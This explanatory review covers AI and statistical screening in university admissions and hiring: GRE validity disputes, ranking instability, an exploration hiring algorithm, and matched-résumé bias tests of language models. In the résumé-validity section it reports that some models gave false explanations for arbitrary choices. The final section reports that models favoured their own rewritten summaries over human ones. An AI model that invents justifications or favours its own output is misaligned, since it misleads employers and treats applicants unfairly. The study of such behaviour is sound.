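Undergraduate admissions offices are also using AI for essays and interviews. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that in 2025 Virginia Tech replaced one of the two people who scored each of an applicant's four short essays with an AI model. Another person steps in if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. The university expected to save at least 8,000 hours. A person still reads every essay, but an error that the reader and the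 model share will go unnoticed. The California Institute of Technology introduced a chatbot that interviews applicants on video about research they have submitted, and faculty review the recordings. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill drew complaints after its student newspaper reported that it was using AI to evaluate the grammar and style of essays. The university then updated its admissions website, where it says that AI provides "data points" and that trained people evaluate every application comprehensively.

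## Reanalysis of past applications

Researchers can test a screening rule on applications that an employer or university has already decided on. They usually train the rule on older files, apply it to newer ones and compare the people it selects with those the reviewers selected. These tests are inexpensive and do not affect applicants, and researchers can try many rules on the same files.

The method is good for showing how a new rule would change the mix of people selected, provided the archive records each applicant's group. It is much less useful for judging whether those people would have been good choices, because the archive has no later results for anyone the new rule selects but the original reviewers rejected (the selective labels problem). Like most of the mathematical models, the method also treats the applicant pool as fixed.

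### Predicting graduate admissions decisions

Some reanalyses only examine which parts of an application predict the committee's decision. In *Using machine learning to understand physics graduate school admissions*, Young and Caballero (2019) did this for 512 domestic applicants to a physics and astronomy PhD programme at a large public university in the American Midwest. The programme had offered places to 48% of them. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on 70% of the applicants, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 30 times with different random splits.

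The model predicted 75.8% of decisions correctly from 14 facts about each applicant, compared with 52.3% for always predicting rejection. It did equally well with only two of those facts, the undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and the score on the physics GRE, a subject test. There was a rough cut-off near 700 on the test but no strict minimum, and a very high GPA could partly make up for a lower score.

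The committee may still have considered letters, essays and research experience, which the model had no access to. If applicants with good grades also tend to have good letters, grades will predict decisions that the letters influenced. Characteristics of the applicant's college did not improve the model's predictions, although the previous university was one of the most heavily weighted features in GRADE. Young and Caballero suggest that faculty may consider the college only when applicants have similar numbers. They could not compare demographic groups because the department did not record demographic information.

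*Identifying, Measuring, and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in AI Admission Systems* (Prakash, 2025), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, compares groups using 9,315 applications to the master's and PhD programmes in computer science at an unnamed public university between 2014 and 2024. Prakash trained a neural network on decisions up to 2022 and tested it on those from 2024. The network used grades, test scores and demographic details, but not essays or letters. It predicted 74% of the 2024 decisions correctly. At the programmes' average acceptance rate of 36%, rejecting everyone would be right 64% of the time.

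The largest gap was between US citizens and everyone else. The impact ratio for non-citizens was 0.34 in the past decisions and 0.25 in the model's. The thesis's figures imply that the department admitted about 73% of citizens and 25% of non-citizens, while the model would have admitted 93% and 23%. A model that can only output yes or no can easily exaggerate a pattern this way. If most citizens were admitted and the model has little other data that separates them, its most accurate prediction for almost every citizen is yes. The two groups may have differed in research experience or other things missing from the data, so the original gap does not prove discrimination. Prakash and Seyam (2025), in *Can AI Transform Graduate Computer Science Admissions?*, warn that a model can turn such a pattern into a rule even if the committee never intended one.

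The thesis's model selected men at a lower rate than other applicants, although the thesis reports that it favoured men. The ratio of the selection rate for women and a few gender-neutral applicants to the rate for men went from 0.96 to 1.29. The thesis also reports that the model amplified bias by 551%. This figure is the growth in the ratio's distance from 1, from about 0.04 to 0.29, and it is large because the initial gap was very small.

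Prakash then tried to reduce the citizenship gap by reweighing the training data. This method gives each combination of group and decision the following weight:

weight = P(group) × P(decision) / P(group and decision)

Fewer non-citizens were admitted than would be expected if citizenship and admission were unrelated, so each admitted non-citizen counted for more in training. This should have narrowed the gap, but the impact ratio fell from 0.25 to 0.08. The thesis's summary lists the change as an improvement, although a ratio further below 1 means a wider gap. A different correction, applied to the model's predictions after training, left the ratio at 0.25. It worked better for race, where it equalised the chances of selection across racial groups for applicants the department had admitted. After applying a standard fairness tool, a university would have to measure every group again to know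 whether the tool had fixed its model.

The thesis also looks for changes after June 2023, when the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions. The number of applicants who did not report their race rose by 66% between the 2023 and 2024 cycles. Among master's applicants, the share who reported being Black fell by 12.8%, and the share who reported being Hispanic fell by 17.9%. Among PhD applicants, the Hispanic share fell from 3.6% to 2.2%, while the Black share rose.

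These changes are hard to attribute to the ruling. The PhD programme averaged about 300 applications a year, so a fall from 3.6% to 2.2% is a difference of about four people. A group's reported share can also fall without any change in who applies if more applicants leave the question blank. Prakash considers one year of data too little for strong conclusions.

### The dispute over GRE scores in physics

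A department that rejects people below a GRE cut-off needs evidence that low scorers do worse. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, argued that the usual admissions measures do not predict who completes a physics doctorate. Equity in Graduate Education's summary of the paper puts the sample at nearly 4,000 students in 27 programmes. The abstract of a talk on this research, *Typical physics PhD admissions parameters limit access to underrepresented groups*, reports that only undergraduate GPA had a statistically significant association with completion in every model, and that the physics GRE had no such association in any model.

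In *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, Weissman (2019) replies that the analysis hid a real relationship. One objection is that the model included the physics and quantitative GRE scores separately, although they are considerably correlated (0.55). Weissman compares this to predicting height from the sizes of someone's left and right shoes. Neither size would appear to matter once the model included the other, but discarding both would be a mistake.

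Weissman combined the two scores, using figures that Miller and colleagues had published. The estimated effect of the combined score was about 4.5 times its standard error, far above the usual significance threshold of about two. Among American students, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the combined score roughly doubled the odds of completing the doctorate, while the same move in GPA multiplied them by about 1.8.

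A score difference that doubles the odds of finishing is useful information, but it is a weak basis for a cut-off. If 60% of students with low scores would finish, doubling the odds means that about 75% of otherwise similar students with high scores would. A department that rejected all the low scorers would turn away three students who would have finished for every two who would not. Weissman agrees that none of the measures is very powerful and takes no position on which criteria departments should use.

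Weissman's other main objection concerns range restriction, which makes a measure look less useful when researchers study only people who already did well on it. Height is a poor guide to who is best on a professional basketball team, because nearly every player is tall. Similarly, Miller and colleagues could study only students who had enrolled in a doctorate, and departments had often used GRE scores to choose them.

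The table shows how strong the effect can be. The middle column covers a case where a score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality among all applicants and the committee selects on that score alone. The last column covers a case where the score and the applicant's letters are unrelated in the whole pool, matter equally for quality and count equally in admission. It shows how much of the score's true effect researchers would find if they studied only the admitted students and had no data on letters.

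| Who is admitted | Correlation of score with quality among those admitted | Share of the score's true effect that researchers would find |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 100% |
| Top 50% | 0.33 | 53% |
| Top 10% | 0.23 | 29% |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | 18% |

In the middle column, an extra point on the test still goes with the same average gain in quality, but the admitted students' scores vary so little that the gain is hard to detect. In the last column, the apparent gain shrinks because students admitted with low scores tend to have excellent letters. A very selective department therefore has the least chance of learning from its own students whether its cut-off works.

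Weissman argues that Miller and colleagues made this worse by including the rank of each student's programme, in three tiers. The model then mostly compared students within a tier, where scores vary less and low scorers are especially likely to have had other strengths. Students in higher-ranked programmes were more likely to finish, even after allowing for their grades and scores. If this is because those programmes help students finish, the model should include rank, because it would otherwise attribute some of that help to the GRE. If it is because those programmes choose better students using letters and research experience, including rank makes the model understate the GRE's value. Weissman thinks the data favour the second explanation but accepts that they cannot settle the question.

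Evidence from programmes that ignored the GRE would help. Weissman cites a 1993 study of a psychology programme that did not use GRE scores in admissions. Scores there had a correlation of between 0.55 and 0.70 with performance in certain courses, much higher than in programmes that select on the test. However, grades in statistics courses are closer to what the GRE measures than completing a physics doctorate is.

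Neither side's results remove the concern about access, because a test can predict completion and still exclude many capable people from groups with lower average scores. *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021), a follow-up to the Miller study, cites evidence that a high physics GRE score seldom helps applicants whom committees would otherwise have overlooked. If so, the test rules out more applicants than it brings to committees' attention.

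### How much a ranking depends on chance

An applicant's rank can change even when the university keeps the same rule and the same kind of data. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, measured this using 59,833 undergraduate applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained a model on three years of admissions decisions and used it to rank the 15,540 applicants in the following year. The top 20% were those whose applications the admissions office would want to read first.

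To see how much the ranking depended on chance, they trained the model 1,000 times. Each time, they drew a new training set at random from the same past applications, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. This procedure, called bootstrapping, imitates the variation that would arise if slightly different people had happened to apply in earlier years. For each applicant, they then calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models picked at random would agree about whether that person belonged in the top 20%:

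self-consistency = 1 − 2M₀M₁ / [M(M − 1)]

M is the number of models, M₁ is the number that put the applicant in the top group, and M₀ is the number that did not. Someone in the top group in all 1,000 models, or in none, has a self-consistency of 1. Self-consistency falls to 0.82 for someone in the top group in 900 models and to about 0.5 for someone there in 500, which is no better than tossing a coin. Lee and colleagues called a result consistent if it reached 0.95, which requires 97.5% of the models to agree.

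| Position across the 1,000 models | With race data | Without race data |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top 20% | 9% of applicants | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Not consistent | 31% | 42% |

Since every model puts 20% of applicants in the top group, more than half of any one model's top group are people whom some of the other models would have left out. Lee and colleagues call these results "arbitrary", a term they apply to applicants who make the top group in 96% of the models as well as those who make it in half of them. Even so, an applicant near the boundary could reasonably object if a university treated the ranking as a precise measure of merit.

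Removing race data raised average arbitrariness (one minus self-consistency) by 39%. Arbitrariness rose for Asian, White, Hispanic and multiracial applicants and for those who had not reported their race. One likely reason is that race had helped to predict the university's past decisions, and without it the models relied on weaker predictors whose importance varied more from one training set to another. For Black applicants, arbitrariness fell slightly because the models left them out of the top group more consistently. Consistency alone is therefore a poor measure of fairness, since a rule that always rejects someone is perfectly consistent.

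Removing race data also reduced the share of underrepresented minorities in the top group from 53% to 20%, compared with 16% of all applicants. The group's average test scores rose by the equivalent of about ten points on the 1,600-point SAT, though many applicants had not submitted scores. The university had admitted or waitlisted 47% of the top group selected with race data and 49% of the group selected without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Leaving out the applicant's intended subject had little effect on any of these figures.

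At this university, two people read every application, so the ranking would change only the order in which they read them. Lee and colleagues assume that the order matters because places may run out before reviewers reach equally good applicants, but they did not measure this. The same instability would do more harm at an institution that used the top 20% as its shortlist. The researchers suggest that future work could average the predictions of many models, which would make the ranking more stable but would not create a meaningful difference between two applicants whom the models can barely separate.

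Human reviewers are inconsistent too. *Fairness And Performance In Harmony* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2024) compared decisions about similar applicants in a set of 870 university applications. On a scale where 1 means that similar applicants always get the same decision, human decisions scored 0.56 to 0.60 and two machine-learning models scored 0.75 to 0.81. The comparison favours the models because the researchers judged similarity by the same kind of information that the models used. A reviewer who noticed a real difference outside that information would appear inconsistent. The score also measures consistency only within each model, so it would not reveal the instability that Lee and colleagues found between models.

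### Hiring as exploration

An employer that interviews only people who resemble its past successes learns little about anyone else. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested an algorithm that selects some applicants because their prospects are uncertain. They used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. The company received about 200 applications per opening, and recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone. About 10% of interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13% of the pool but less than 5% of hires.

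The researchers trained two algorithms on the 2,617 people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Both estimated the chance that an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The algorithms then chose from the 39,947 applications that arrived from 2018 onwards, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. After every 100 applications, the researchers added new results to the training data.

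The supervised algorithm simply picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploration algorithm used a method called upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B = √[ (x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄) ]

Here x is the list of an applicant's characteristics, x̄ is the average list and V measures how much those characteristics varied in the training data. The bonus is large for someone who differs from the average in ways that are rare among the company's interviewees. The factor of 1.96 makes the score the top of a 95% confidence range, so the algorithm ranks people by how good they might plausibly be.

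Suppose the only characteristic is a type of degree that 5% of the 2,617 past interviewees held. Applicants with that degree get a bonus of about 0.17, and everyone else gets about 0.01. Someone with the degree and an 8% estimated chance of being hired would score 0.25, ahead of someone without it whose estimated chance is 20%. If the company interviewed four times as many people with the degree, the bonus would fall by about half. Their selection would then depend more on how well earlier interviewees with the degree had done.

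The bonus depends on all of an applicant's characteristics together, including education, work history, race and gender. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average, but with so few interview places, small differences can affect who gets an interview. The table shows the results, along with two variants the researchers tested.

| Selection method | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
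|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploration without race, ethnicity or gender data | 14% | Slightly below 27% |
| Supervised algorithm with a quota | 19% | About 10% |

Both main algorithms appear to choose people whom the company is far more likely to hire, but they have opposite effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. If everyone else is treated as one group, the impact ratio for Black and Hispanic applicants is about 0.68 under the recruiters and 0.29 under the supervised algorithm. The exploration algorithm selects Black and Hispanic applicants at a higher rate than everyone else, whose impact ratio is about 0.48. All three ratios are below four-fifths. Li and colleagues show that more diversity need not mean fewer successful interviews, but the exploration algorithm does not equalise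 selection rates.

Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the exploration algorithm reduced the Black and Hispanic share, though it stayed above the recruiters' level. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. When race was visible, Asian applicants received smaller exploration bonuses because they shared a very common characteristic. Hiding it made their less common educational and work backgrounds stand out more.

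The quota required those selected to match the make-up of each batch of 100 applicants, which usually meant choosing about one Black or Hispanic person per batch. The algorithm had to do this even when a batch contained no strong Black or Hispanic candidates, and it could not choose several when there were many. A quota over a whole year's applicants might do better, so this is weak evidence about quotas in a PhD programme that considers all its applicants at once.

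### Estimating outcomes for people never interviewed

Li and colleagues could measure the demographics of the applicants the algorithms selected without knowing who would have been hired. They needed that information to calculate hiring rates, but many of those applicants had never been interviewed. The researchers approached this problem in three ways.

They began with applicants the company had interviewed. To represent the recruiters' preferences, they trained another model to predict whom the recruiters would choose. Among the quarter of interviewees whom this model ranked highest, about 10% were hired, no more than among interviewees in general. The figure was about 18% for the supervised algorithm's top quarter and 20% for the exploration algorithm's. These are real outcomes, but they cover only people who were interviewed, so recruiters might still have been good at removing hopeless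 applicants before the interviews.

The estimates of 32% and 27% come from inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to interviewees of a kind that recruiters seldom chose. Suppose an algorithm selects 100 people of a type that recruiters interview half the time and 100 of a type that they interview 5% of the time. In the records, 10 of the 50 interviewees of the first type were hired, and two of the five interviewees of the second type were hired. The estimated hiring rates are 20% and 40%, which average 30%. If only one of those five had been hired, the overall estimate would have been 20%.

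This method assumes that interviewees resemble the people with similar records whom recruiters rejected. That is fairly plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and generally did not see cover letters. However, recruiters saw some details that the researchers had simplified, such as the exact university. The direct evidence supports roughly a doubling of the hiring rate in the top quarter of interviewees, but the larger gains depend on the weighting.

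Li and colleagues checked the assumption using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot strong applicants from details missing from the data, the few people whom strict recruiters passed should have done better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters passed, but they did no better.

The random assignment also let the researchers study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Among them, an estimated 8.5% of those with high exploration scores were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. For the supervised algorithm, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences favour the algorithms but could be due to chance. The evidence that following the supervised algorithm would reduce diversity was clearer, since 4.5% of its high-scoring borderline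 applicants were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of the low-scoring ones.

Being hired also depends on the interviewers' judgement. Performance ratings would be a better test, but only 296 people in the training data had been rated. In small samples of employees, those recruiters had been most likely to choose were less likely to get a top rating, while the algorithms' scores had weak or positive associations with ratings and promotions. These results give no sign that recruiters were passing over applicants who were more likely to be hired in order to find better workers, but the samples are too small to rule it out.

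The study provides less evidence about learning over time than its title suggests. If the exploration algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, the algorithm could learn from only those five. Its uncertainty about theatre graduates, and therefore their bonus, would stay high for longer than in real use. Over the 16 months of the test, the Black and Hispanic share did not clearly decline, and neither algorithm visibly improved.

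### Comparing the treatments of missing outcomes

The choice of what to do about rejected applicants can create or remove a group difference by itself. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants are equally good, but a company interviews 100 people from group A and only 50 from group B, chosen at random within each group. It hires 20% of the interviewees from both. A model that knows only each applicant's group would produce these estimates:

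| What the model is trained to predict | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company interviewed the applicant | 10% | 5% |
| Whether it hired them, counting everyone not interviewed as a failure | 2% | 1% |
| Whether it hired them, using interviewees only | 20% | 20% |

Young and Caballero, Prakash, and Lee and colleagues all trained their models on past decisions, as the designers of GRADE did. This avoids the problem of missing outcomes, but in the example a model trained this way learns to prefer group A. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by also counting waitlisted applicants as strong when they evaluated the rankings. This added 16% of applicants to the 5% the university had accepted, but the evaluation still relied on the admissions office's opinion.

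Counting rejected people as failures has the same fault, although the model appears to predict hiring. Li and colleagues decided against this approach and trained their algorithms only on interviewees, which gives the right answer in the example. But their method would overrate group B if the company had used information that the model lacked to choose the 50 best people from B. Miller and colleagues also studied only people who had been selected, but they had no random assignment to check for this problem, which makes the dispute over the GRE so hard to settle with their data.

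An employer could obtain some of the missing outcomes by using the exploration algorithm for real and interviewing everyone it selected.

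## Matched-résumé tests of language models

A matched-résumé test does not require data on how well applicants would have done in the job. Researchers prepare applications that are identical except for a signal such as the name, so any consistent difference in the decisions must come from that signal. Social scientists have used the method on human employers for decades and now use it on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can rate an application from written instructions, without training on an employer's past decisions.

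### Human baselines

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names (rates of about 9.7% and 6.5%). Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger test, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the gap in favour of White names in that study as 1.6 percentage points within the same employer, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.1 points.

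Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures give an impact ratio of 0.67, well under the four-fifths threshold. Gaps in percentage points are harder to interpret because the same gap means a lower ratio when fewer people pass.

### Racial gaps in 14 models

An early test of AI found a similar preference for White names. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. These models favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most, according to a summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The 85% figure does not measure how strongly the models favoured those names.

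Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models released by eight developers between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 advertisements for entry-level American jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

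GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, returned a yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. OpenAI's models went from favouring White names in 2023 to slightly favouring Black names in 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 points) and to no significant gap in 2026 (GPT-5.4-mini).

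Only discordant pairs, in which the two candidates get different answers, provide evidence of a gap. A pair with two yeses or two noes adds equally to both groups. GPT-3.5-turbo had 1,396 discordant pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of them and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is the gap of 2.12 points. McNemar's test measures whether such a split is too uneven to be chance:

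χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts, so the result is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues repeated the calculation on random samples of whole advertisements, which gave a 95% range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The average gap can be small even when many decisions depend on the name. Llama-3.1-8B, which favoured Black names by 3.01 points, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. These figures imply that it accepted only the Black-named candidate about 2,180 times and only the White-named candidate about 1,460 times, so most of the differences cancel out in the average.

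The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favoured women by up to 5.80 points and two showed no gap.

The claim that the direction has reversed between generations is based on a single model from 2023. The job advertisements in the test also listed only a company, job title, location and date. With so little information about the job, a model may rely on the name more than it would with a full description.

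### The effect of alignment training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and meet human preferences, a stage called alignment. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found that alignment produces most of the preference for women and Black candidates. They tested 29 models on candidates for jobs in 177 occupations, and for ten of those models they had versions from before and after alignment. They stated each candidate's race, gender and any disability instead of signalling them through names.

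Aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In past field experiments, human employers responded positively to women 4% more often than to men, but to Black candidates 32% less often than to White ones and to disabled candidates 41% less often than to non-disabled ones.

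Across the ten pairs of models, alignment increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large because the original effects were small. They imply that the advantage for women grew from about 3% to 13%, the advantage for Black candidates from about 2% to 10%, and the disability penalty from about 3% to 8%. But the models also barely responded to qualifications before alignment, and alignment increased the weight they gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. Alignment therefore made the models more sensitive to almost everything about a candidate, and the disability penalty grew proportionally less than the weight on education or experience.

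When a candidate's work experience was missing, alignment also introduced a penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates. Applicants starting their careers could therefore fare worse than the averages suggest.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in the alignment data for Olmo 3, a model family with public training data. The safety examples mentioned disability nearly as often as race and gender, but examples supporting a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This gap is consistent with the disability penalty, but a pattern across only three groups cannot establish the cause.

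### Ratings of real teaching applicants

Real applications contain much more information than these short profiles. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used applications for teaching jobs that they obtained from a large Texas school district through a public-records request. They had a résumé and a video interview transcript for each of 801 applicants. They made eight versions of each application, changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and had eight models rate every version from 1 to 5.

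The models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally also rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than White ones, though the racial differences were smaller for two models developed by Mistral. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, left out the interviews, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

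Gaebler and colleagues also calculated impact ratios from GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when only a rating of 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. When a 3 was enough, there was almost no difference. The estimates are imprecise, so the change in direction may be due to chance. Removing names and pronouns had little effect on the ratios. Most of the differences between groups therefore probably came from the rest of the application, either because qualifications differed or because the model responded to other signs of race and gender.

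### Why the results point in different directions

A model's age cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 produced opposite results in different tests. It favoured White and male names when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer, but rated women and minority applicants higher in the teaching applications. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they differed in the job, the instructions and the amount of information about each applicant.

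Results also depend on the kind of decision. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. For every model, in both roles, the average estimate was between 1% and 2.8% higher for men. Besides changing the names, the researchers had added words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the wording was identical, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. An employer that used such models both to choose whom to call back and to set salaries might call back more women but offer them less money than men.

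Keita and colleagues also summarise earlier tests with conflicting results. An and co-authors (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés and found higher scores for women but lower scores for Black men. An average over all Black applicants could hide that result. In a 2024 study, models' acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of the instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once they added realistic details about the job. The resulting gaps in interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

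Names are an imperfect signal of race because they also suggest income, education and citizenship. When Keita and colleagues checked whether four models recognised the intended groups, the models identified Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but White versions only 8% of the time. In most of the remaining White cases, they answered that they could not tell. Comparing these versions is therefore closer to comparing a résumé that signals race with one that does not than to comparing two equally clear signals. Including any name can also change the score. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models rated résumés with Black, Hispanic or White names lower than a résumé with no name, while others rated named résumés higher.

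Forcing a model to choose between two equal candidates can create an apparent bias. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés, changing only a section on community activities and interests. When nine models had to pick one résumé from each pair, they overwhelmingly picked the first. In one comparison with the Anglo version, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, which looks like severe adverse impact. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disparity disappeared. When the models scored résumés separately, minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

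If hundreds of applicants have nearly identical scores and the employer has 40 interview places, even a consistent difference of 0.1 points could determine who gets them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines this effect using the top-score rate. For each job, a model scores 41 résumés with the same relevant content, so all should tie for the highest score. The top-score rate is the share of jobs in which a group's résumé reaches that score. Chen and Xiao also calculated it, but their estimates were very imprecise and the groups' ranking changed from model to model.

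### Picking the better candidate

A model could treat every group equally and still choose the weaker candidate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether nine models could recognise the better of two candidates. They used AI to write résumés that exactly met the requirements in 186 real job advertisements. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. The models could choose either candidate or abstain.

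When the résumés differed by one qualification, the models chose the better candidate between 44% and 93% of the time, depending on the model and which AI wrote the résumés. With three differences, most models were right more than 95% of the time. The table shows results for software-engineering jobs, averaged over one, two and three differences. The last column covers pairs with equal qualifications, for which the correct answer is to abstain.

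| Model | Chose the better candidate | Abstained | Chose the worse candidate | Abstained between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | About 0% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | About 0% | 95% |

The two Llama models picked the better candidate about equally often, but the larger one seldom picked the worse candidate. An employer could send the pairs on which the larger model abstained to a person for full review. Gemma detected real differences well, but it also picked a winner in 63% of pairs with no difference. Some models produced false explanations for such choices, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar.

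Demographic signals mostly affected choices between equally qualified candidates. When one candidate was better qualified, the models' errors favoured each group at similar rates. When the candidates were equal and the résumés included an explicit signal, such as an award from an association for Black professionals, the models wrongly chose White men 14% of the time and other groups 24% of the time on average. When abstaining was not an option, they selected White men least often, although GPT-5's selection rates were nearly equal. Shortlisting software usually cannot abstain, and a large pool can contain many nearly equal candidates around the threshold.

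Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with real résumés from an online forum, and the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. This version still compares only pairs in which one candidate has all of the other's qualifications and more. Employers often have to weigh different strengths, such as a better degree against longer experience, and the test has no correct answer for those cases.

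### Résumés without names

Removing names does not reliably hide an applicant's background. *Small Changes, Big Impact* attributed most of the remaining clues to the languages that applicants listed. Chen and Xiao therefore listed only English on every résumé, but the models still identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time. The models were always right when the activities section contained explicit clues. With subtle clues, the rate varied from 9% to 69% between models. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from teaching applications, and models could still infer race and gender.

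A model can recognise someone's background without using it in a decision, and the tiny score differences in Chen and Xiao's test suggest that their models mostly did not use it. However, a name-swapping test cannot rule out that a model uses background. If software deletes names before scoring, changing the name will never change the score, even if the software penalises applicants for other signs of the same background. GRADE's zero weight on gender was weak evidence of fairness for a similar reason.

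### Strict thresholds and unstable decisions

The normal-curve calculation predicts that a small average gap will produce a lower impact ratio at a stricter threshold. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) uses "tails" to mean unusually large changes in wording, not applicants with very high scores, so it does not test this prediction.

In one study, four models wrote nearly a million short summaries of synthetic résumés under names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Three sentences in each summary were factual and barely changed with the name. The fourth evaluated the candidate, and its wording sometimes changed a great deal. One summary for a chief executive's job credited the candidate with "the ability to direct staff", while the version under another name listed "staff management" among the candidate's past work.

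Two models then scored each candidate's fit from 1 to 10, and the researchers calculated how often changing the name would change whether the candidate passed. With a pass mark of 6, this happened in 3% to 6% of comparisons between names when the models saw the full résumé, and in 9% to 10% when they saw only the evaluative sentence. Scores based on the full résumé differed slightly by race, which explained at most about 0.1% of the variation. Scores based on the evaluative sentence did not consistently favour any group, so comparing groups' selection rates would not reveal how often the name changed the result.

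For full résumés, the share of changed decisions stayed stable as the pass mark rose, so the study gives no evidence that average gaps between groups grow when the pass mark is high. The impact ratios in Gaebler and colleagues' teaching data did vary with the pass mark, but they are too imprecise to settle the question.

Nghiem and colleagues also found a simple way to detect fragile decisions. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name caused an unusually large change in wording, running the model again with the same name did too. An employer could run its software twice and send unstable results for full review, without knowing any applicant's race or gender.

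### Preference for AI-written applications

An applicant's choice of writing tool can also affect the result. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing became common. Each model rewrote the summary at the top of each résumé, then chose between its own version and the human one without seeing the rest of the résumé. The researchers adjusted for length, tone and other measurable features.

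The five larger commercial and open models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. The bias is the share of choices for the model's own text minus the share for the human text, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. When the researchers checked three models against human judges, the models sometimes chose their own summary even when the judges preferred the original. Preferences between summaries by different models were less consistent, and GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

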